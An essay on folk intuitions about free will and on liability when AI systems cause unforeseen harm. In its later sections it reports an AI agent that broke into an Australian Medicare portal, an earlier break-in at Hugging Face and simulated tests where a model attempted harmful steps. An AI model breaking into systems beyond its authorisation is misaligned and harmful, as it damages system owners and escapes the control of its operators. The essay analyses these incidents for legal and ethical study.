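Nichols and Knobe suspect that most people hold an incompatibilist theory and that anger at Bill overrides it. To test this, they compared a man who rapes a stranger with a man who cheats on his taxes. In Universe A, a clear majority said the rapist could be fully responsible, but most said the tax cheat could not. In Universe B, most said both could be. Emotion can influence such judgements. In an experiment by Jennifer Lerner and her colleagues, people who had just watched a video of a bully beating up a teenager gave harsher verdicts on unrelated cases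 of negligence.

Even so, Nichols and Knobe accept that the emotional answer could be the competent one. People with impaired emotions sometimes make bizarre moral judgements, so feelings may be part of how we normally recognise responsibility. When the researchers pointed out the conflict to 19 students and asked which judgement they would keep, ten chose the general principle and nine the verdict on Bill.

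Anger also can't explain why 79% of students thought Jeremy went jogging of his own free will. But that question was about free will rather than responsibility, and it used a different description of determinism. A computer that foresees a jog may sound less threatening than a universe in which the jog had to happen. A broader motive might explain more of the results. Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019) argue in *Forget the Folk* that people call free will compatible with determinism when they want to keep holding someone responsible.

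### A scanner that predicts every decision

The supercomputer works from the state of the whole world, but Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, asked about a predictor that works from a person's brain. In their story, neuroscientists can predict every decision with 100% accuracy before the person is aware of making it, though real forecasts from brain activity are far less accurate. Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, describe the device the neuroscientists use as a lightweight cap. In one version, the scientists correctly predict that a woman called Jill will vote for a candidate called Green, and in another they use the technology to make her vote for his opponent.

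Most people said that Jill was free and responsible when her actions were only predicted, but most did not when she was manipulated. The results were similar when the researchers stressed that thoughts are physical, and when they replaced the scanner with mindreaders in a story suggesting that the mind is separate from the brain.

Other studies also suggest that people worry about interference. *What does "free will" mean?* (2025) tested Sapolsky's demand that a free choice be independent of everything outside a person's control. It gave 197 Americans stories about people whose behaviour was shaped by their preferences, genetic traits, brain function or advertising, and in each case most participants said the person had free will. Most denied it to someone given a drug that compels obedience. Nichols and Knobe describe an earlier experiment with such a drug, in which kidnappers order a man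 to do something immoral. Participants held him more responsible if he had already wanted to do it, although their ratings were low either way.

### Do people believe the prediction?

Participants may say that Jill is free only because they don't accept that the scanner is always right. Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, tested this by giving Jill's story to American adults online, with extra questions. They call it intrusion when someone's own belief in undetermined choices leads her to misread a story that rules them out. In a second version, Jill presses a button with her left hand, as scientists predicted from her brain activity. These are the answers from people who read that the scientists only predicted her choice:

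| | Voting | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|
| Jill chose freely | 94% | 97% |
| Of those, she could have acted differently after the predictive brain activity | 69% | 24% |
| Of those, she could have changed her mind once she was aware of what she was going to do | 84% | 62% |

The voting results support the objection. If the scanner is always right, a woman whose brain already shows a vote for Green will vote for Green. The button results are less clear. Nearly everyone still said Jill was free, but only 24% of them said she could have used the other hand after the brain activity occurred, while 62% said she could have changed her mind later still, when she became aware of her decision. At least 38% must therefore have contradicted themselves or read the two questions differently.

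Part of the problem may be that "could" is ambiguous. Someone might accept that Jill was certain to vote for Green and still say, in roughly Moore and Ayer's sense, that she could have changed her mind. Rose and colleagues therefore asked another group whether someone with exactly the same brain activity as Jill could still decide to use the right hand. The average answer was 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree". This is better evidence that people were rejecting the prediction without saying so.

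In the last experiment, the universe starts again from just before Jill's decision, as in van Inwagen's story about Alice. Participants estimated the chance that she would use her right hand this time. In the prediction story, 69% gave a figure other than 0% or 100%, which Rose and colleagues count as belief in an undetermined choice. But 48% also gave such a figure in the manipulation story, where scientists control which hand she uses. Some of these answers may reflect uncertainty about what the scientists would do the second time, rather than a belief about Jill's will.

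So these studies show that telling people about a perfect predictor, at least in a few paragraphs, seldom makes them think a choice is unfree. We can't conclude from the high figures for free will that most people are compatibilists.

### When people think reasons have no effect

Misreading can also lead participants to deny that an agent is free. Some people take determinism to mean that a person's beliefs and desires have no effect on what she does, because earlier causes bypass them. Hardly any philosopher on either side thinks determinism implies this. If participants deny that Jeremy is free because they think he would rob the bank whatever he believed or wanted, their answer doesn't support incompatibilism.

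In *Freedom and Chance*, Carstensen (2021) tried to prevent both mistakes. In his first experiment, 158 people without philosophy degrees read about universes where decisions come from beliefs, desires and intentions. In the deterministic universe, those mental states "had to occur exactly as they did", and if time were turned back repeatedly, Louis would choose French fries every time. In a probabilistic universe, Peter would sometimes choose fries and sometimes salad. Participants rated whether free will was possible in each universe, then answered comprehension questions.

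Among those who understood the stories, the most common view was that determinism rules out free will and chance does not. These people apparently don't share van Inwagen's worry about luck. Carstensen then compared physicalists, who think everything is physical, with dualists, who think the mind is a separate substance. The physicalists at first seemed more likely to see determinism as a threat to free will, but this was because more of them mistook determinism for the claim that thoughts have no effects. Once he corrected for this mistake, both groups judged free will incompatible with determinism.

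One of the checks asked whether the person in the story could have done otherwise. Someone who thinks Louis could have had a salad if he had wanted one may answer yes, so the check can exclude compatibilists as well as people who misread the story. This makes Carstensen's result weaker evidence against ordinary compatibilism than it looks.

Researchers also disagree about how much bypassing explains. *Freedom From What?* (2022) grouped people by whether they took "freedom" to mean freedom from constraint. Among those who didn't, beliefs about whether desires and decisions had any effect accounted for little of the link between determinism and lack of freedom. Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, suggests taking the strange answers at face value. People who say that nobody in a deterministic universe could resist a craving for ice cream may think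 determinism rules out even that ordinary kind of self-control. This is possible, but anyone who believes it disagrees with most incompatibilist philosophers as well as with compatibilists.

### Robots that seem to feel

People may be less inclined to assume that robots have an undetermined will. In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall described humanoid robots to people and asked what the robots could feel, how well they could reason and whether they had free will. People were more willing to attribute free will and responsibility to a robot if they thought it could feel emotions.

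This finding fits badly with List's claim that free will doesn't require consciousness, at least as an account of what people ordinarily mean by free will. It fits better with Keshet's view that an agent's choices have to matter to it. But an association between two ratings doesn't show which judgement comes first, and someone who thinks of a robot as a person may credit it with both feelings and free will. A better test would describe two robots that reason equally well, only one of which feels anything, and separately vary whether an engineer can predict what they do.

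A company that can run a copy of an AI system to predict its next action can usually also change its weights or instructions. If the results about Jill extend to machines, people may deny that such a system is free because someone can control it, even if they don't mind that someone can predict it.

### What can people's opinions show?

No survey can establish whether anyone has free will. More than 90% of the Utah students thought human decisions were undetermined, but their opinion is not evidence about physics or the brain. The 83% figure also doesn't show that Jeremy deserves blame, since a sceptic can say that most people are wrong about what others deserve.

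Surveys can test claims about what people mean by free will. If ordinary people think of it as something determinism would destroy, compatibilists may be defending a revised idea of it and should say so. If they don't, incompatibilists can't treat their own view as the natural starting point. Lam and Yeung, in *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, reviewed 36 studies with 10,176 participants and found the results on determinism inconclusive, so neither side can claim much support yet. Knobe argues in *Conflicting Intuitions* that such disagreements lie mainly within individuals, who are drawn to both answers. If he is right, more studies may not settle the question.

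Surveys can also test steps in philosophers' arguments. In his argument about Professor Plum, Pereboom treats control by neuroscientists and an ordinary deterministic life as relevantly alike. In pilot studies, Nahmias and colleagues found that almost everyone denied freedom to a person under neural control, while most granted it to Jeremy, so ordinary people evidently see a difference. Pereboom can reply that they haven't compared the cases closely enough, and his two intermediate stories are meant to make them do so.

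## Who is responsible when an AI system acts unpredictably?

Most people blame Jeremy, a hypothetical bank robber, even though a computer predicted his crime. AI systems can instead cause harm that nobody foresaw. The people who built the system can then say they didn't know what it would do, and the system itself may not be the kind of thing that can deserve blame.

### Control and knowledge

On the traditional view, a person is responsible for what happens only if she had control over it and knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. Unpredictability in practice mainly affects knowledge. The bank's managers can switch off the loan program at any time, so they have basic control over it, but they don't know which deserving applicants it will turn down tomorrow. This also weakens their control, because they can't prevent a particular mistake without foreseeing it.

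Ignorance excuses people only if it isn't their own fault. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug has an excuse if the drug was mislabelled, but not if the nurse never reads labels.

Whether an AI system is predictable in principle makes almost no difference to who is responsible for its actions. Suppose a program wrongly refuses a loan. Its engineers assume that a forgotten rule caused the refusal, but later discover that the cause was a random input from radioactive decay. When the program refused the loan, the managers knew just as little as they would have if a rule had caused it.

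### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn will increasingly cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He starts with ordinary products. If a man uses a candle in the normal way and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The user learns from instructions, even unwritten ones, what a product will do, and so takes over control of it from the maker.

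No manual can do this for a machine that changes its own behaviour. In one of Matthias's examples, a system of lifts that learns from the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which proves very expensive. The manufacturer points out that the lifts have changed their own settings since it installed them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

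1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes being able to predict it.
2. Some machines keep learning while in use, by trial and error, in surroundings their makers can't foresee.
3. So neither the makers nor the users can predict or control everything these machines do, and some errors are unavoidable.
4. So it would be unjust to hold the makers or users responsible for those errors.
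5. The traditional rules offer nobody else to hold responsible.

A responsibility gap arises when an unpredictable machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for blame. Matthias thinks the gap will widen because people won't give up such machines.

Matthias writes that the manufacturer is "in principle" unable to predict the machine, but the lifts are predictable in principle. A copy of their software would reproduce the half-hour wait if it received a record of every button press. The manufacturer can't predict the lifts in practice because it can't know beforehand who will press which button. Matthias says in a footnote that the outcome of the debate about determinism doesn't affect his problem.

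Current language models fit step 2 less well than the lifts do, because they don't normally keep learning while people use them. Engineers can therefore test the same model that customers will get. But they can't test it on every possible input, so the worry in step 3 remains.

### Responsibility for releasing the system

The weakest step is from 3 to 4. A maker may be unable to predict a particular error and still be responsible for releasing a machine she knew would make errors of that kind. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car at the moment of the crash, but we blame him because he chose to drink and drive.

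Matthias accepts in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts if the manual doesn't warn of the dangers, but he calls this a different point. He also thinks statistical forecasts can't settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance doesn't guarantee that a given lift will make no errors.

But someone can be responsible for a risk without being certain of the outcome. A company that sells 1,000 of these lifts can expect about 30 to fall short, even if it doesn't know which ones. Selling them may be reasonable if those 30 only make people late, but not if they sometimes drop their passengers.

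This reply makes the company responsible for taking the risk, which may not be the same as being responsible for the harm. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. Suppose two companies sell equally risky robot dogs, and only one company's dog injures a child. It is hard to see why that company should deserve more blame, since both took the same risk, yet only that company has to answer to the child's family. The same puzzle arises with two equally drunk drivers, only one of whom hits a pedestrian.

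### What institutions can and can't fill

People who suffer harm want compensation, an explanation and some assurance that it won't happen again, as well as someone to blame. Institutions can provide the first three without finding a culprit. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who remotely controls a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. We don't hold anyone responsible, and society bears the cost. Taxes and insurance spread such costs widely.

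An institution can also appoint someone to answer for a system, but this works badly if that person can't catch its mistakes. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to check every diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose, and making a local nurse sign the results would only make the nurse a scapegoat. But whoever decided to use the program there can still explain why its benefits seemed worth the errors.

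The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people expect an explanation when something goes wrong, and that more complex systems make it harder to say who was responsible. Good records help explain what happened and who was responsible, even when they would not have helped anyone predict the harm.

Sometimes nobody is to blame for the harm an AI system causes. The makers of the robot dog might have tested it for years in hundreds of homes without seeing it gallop, and the child's parents might have been careful too. Insurance could pay for the injury even though nobody was at fault, as it can when the brakes fail on a well-maintained car. It is more unusual for a machine to do something that would be a crime if a person did it on purpose, when nobody intended it.

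### What does the law require people to foresee?

Under negligence law, people have to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Courts ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen that type of harm, even if not the exact events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. The workers could not have foreseen an explosion, but the House of Lords ruled that they could have foreseen a child burning himself on a lamp, which was enough for liability.

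How much care is reasonable depends partly on the odds. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 200 chance, each time it runs, of breaking into someone else's computer and doing $1 million of damage. The expected loss is $5,000 per run. If cutting off its internet access would prevent this and cost only $500 per run, leaving it connected is negligent, although nobody can say which run will go wrong. The calculation uses just the kind of statistical knowledge that Matthias dismisses. It does need some estimate of P, which may be hard to get for a new system.

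Strict liability makes people pay for certain harms however careful they were. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares AI developers to the owner of a tiger. If she doesn't lock the cage, she is responsible for what the tiger does, because she knew what it could do. Nelson's argument is about carelessness, but the common law has traditionally been stricter about wild animals and makes the owner pay even if she locked the cage. Her liability doesn't depend on her being a bad person, only on the judgment that someone who keeps a tiger should pay for the harm it does.

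Criminal law usually requires more than negligence. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who knowingly access a computer without authorisation. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that even if an AI agent means to break in, it will be hard to attribute that intention to the company. Another former official thought prosecutors could use other laws against a company that tests its agents recklessly.

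| Legal standard | What the other side must usually prove | Does it help the company that nobody predicted the act? |
|---|---|---|
| Intention or knowledge | The company meant the act or knew of it | Yes |
| Recklessness | The company knew of a serious risk and took it anyway | Only if it was unaware of the risk |
| Negligence | A reasonable company would have foreseen this type of harm and taken more care | Only if the type of harm was unforeseeable too |
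| Strict liability | The dangerous or defective thing caused the harm | Usually not |

### New rules in Europe and California

The European Union has had rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new Product Liability Directive is due to cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It imposes strict liability, so an injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

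The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. When courts decide whether a product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, they must consider its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid liability just by saying that the product had changed itself, as the lift company did. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one once the injured person has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer then has to disprove it.

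Unpredictability helps the manufacturer only if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. A manufacturer that proves this can generally avoid paying compensation, although member states may restrict this defence. Proving it is much harder than proving that the manufacturer's own engineers were surprised.

California has taken a narrower approach with *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026. The bill created *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

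The California law doesn't impose strict liability. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted, people in the state were already responsible for injuries they caused through a lack of ordinary care. A company can no longer avoid that responsibility by arguing that the agent made the decision, but it can argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen this type of harm.

### The Medicare breach

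In June 2026, an AI agent at OpenAI broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister released to parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then broke into the portal, which Services Australia runs, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw personal information.

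Whoever wrote the task probably couldn't have foreseen that the agent would break into this portal on 19 June. But in a negligence case, a court would ask whether OpenAI should have foreseen that an agent with internet access might enter some computer system without permission. OpenAI can point out that the best-known incident of this kind, in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, only came to light in July. The company has described its models' behaviour in such incidents as unexpected and unprecedented.

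Several experts find this unconvincing. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh says OpenAI could easily have prevented the break-ins, for example by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Dana McKay of RMIT University says the models are designed to overcome obstacles. A login page or a refused request is an obstacle, so McKay's point suggests that the type of harm was foreseeable. The missing safeguards are weaker evidence of that, because developers may have designed them mainly for other dangers, such as users who ask for help with crimes.

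Anyone monitoring the agent could also have taken its failed attempt at the other agency as a warning. OpenAI has since added monitoring that lets staff intervene immediately and stop training when a model misuses the internet, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). OpenAI couldn't excuse itself merely by saying that nobody was watching, because a court would have to decide whether a reasonable company would already have had such monitoring in June.

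Services Australia could foresee that someone might attack a public website, and its portal had a weakness. It might therefore share some of the fault, but that doesn't excuse OpenAI.

OpenAI's later conduct is easier to judge because it had nothing to do with unpredictability. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first and should have told those affected much sooner. People at OpenAI knew what had happened and could have notified the agency at any time, so they met both traditional conditions for responsibility.

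A criminal case would be harder. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told Information Age that an AI agent has no legal personality and so can't hold intent or knowledge. Prosecutors would have to prove that a person or the company had the required state of mind, which he thinks will be very difficult if the operator neither directed nor foresaw what the agent did. In October, the Australian government was still considering whether the breach had broken any laws.

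When the inquiry asked whether an OpenAI model could break into water, gas or oil facilities, Kwon said the company didn't know, because it would depend on the facility's security. That answer should make it hard for OpenAI to claim, in the next such case, that it could not have foreseen this type of harm.

### What if the system had free will?

Even if the agent that broke into the portal had free will in List's sense, it might not deserve blame, because List thinks responsibility also requires the ability to think morally. If it also had that ability and understood why breaking in was wrong, many compatibilists would have little reason to excuse it.

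An AI agent would be hard to punish. It owns nothing, so it couldn't compensate anyone. Engineers could delete it, but a thousand copies of the same model might be working on other tasks, and it isn't clear whether those copies would share the blame. Governments could still give AI systems legal personality without settling whether they have free will, since companies are legal persons and nobody had to show first that companies have it.

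The makers of an AI system might still be to blame for what it does, even if it has free will. Another person's free choice sometimes reduces blame, so a shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife isn't usually to blame if the customer stabs someone with it. But in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), seven boys from a youth detention centre escaped at night from an island where officers were supposed to be supervising them, and damaged a yacht. The boys had as much free will as anyone, but the House of Lords ruled that the Home Office could be liable for the officers' carelessness because this was just the kind of thing the boys were likely to do if nobody watched them.

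An AI developer that knows its agents sometimes break into other people's systems is more like the officers than the shopkeeper. Blaming one party also doesn't have to reduce the blame on another, since two people who rob a bank together can each deserve as much blame as if they had acted alone. The developer's blame should therefore shrink only to the extent that it had good reason to trust the system.

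### How a sceptic could justify restrictions

A free-will sceptic thinks that neither the agent nor anyone at OpenAI deserves blame, but can still support restrictions. Pereboom compares dangerous criminals to people with dangerous infectious diseases. We may quarantine people with such diseases, although they don't deserve it, because others have a right to protection. He argues that we may detain dangerous criminals for the same reason, as long as we restrict them no more than safety requires and try to help them change.

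A free will sceptic can still support restricting a dangerous AI system, which could mean cutting off its internet access, retraining it or taking it out of use. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 often attempted a harmful step, while two other models never did. A sceptic can treat these models differently without asking which deserves it. She can also support fines for careless companies, because they give companies a reason to be more careful, and compensation, because it helps the people harmed.

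Someone who believes in deserved punishment looks mainly at what the offender has done, while the sceptic's justification for detention depends more on predicting what he is likely to do next. A serious objection in the human case is that a forecast could justify locking up a man who has done nothing wrong. Pereboom's limits on detention reduce this danger but don't remove it, because forecasts about individuals are often wrong.

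The objection is much weaker against restricting an AI system that has no experiences or interests, because a mistaken forecast would not harm the system. Engineers can keep a new model off the internet before it has done any harm, and grant access later if further tests show that they were too cautious.
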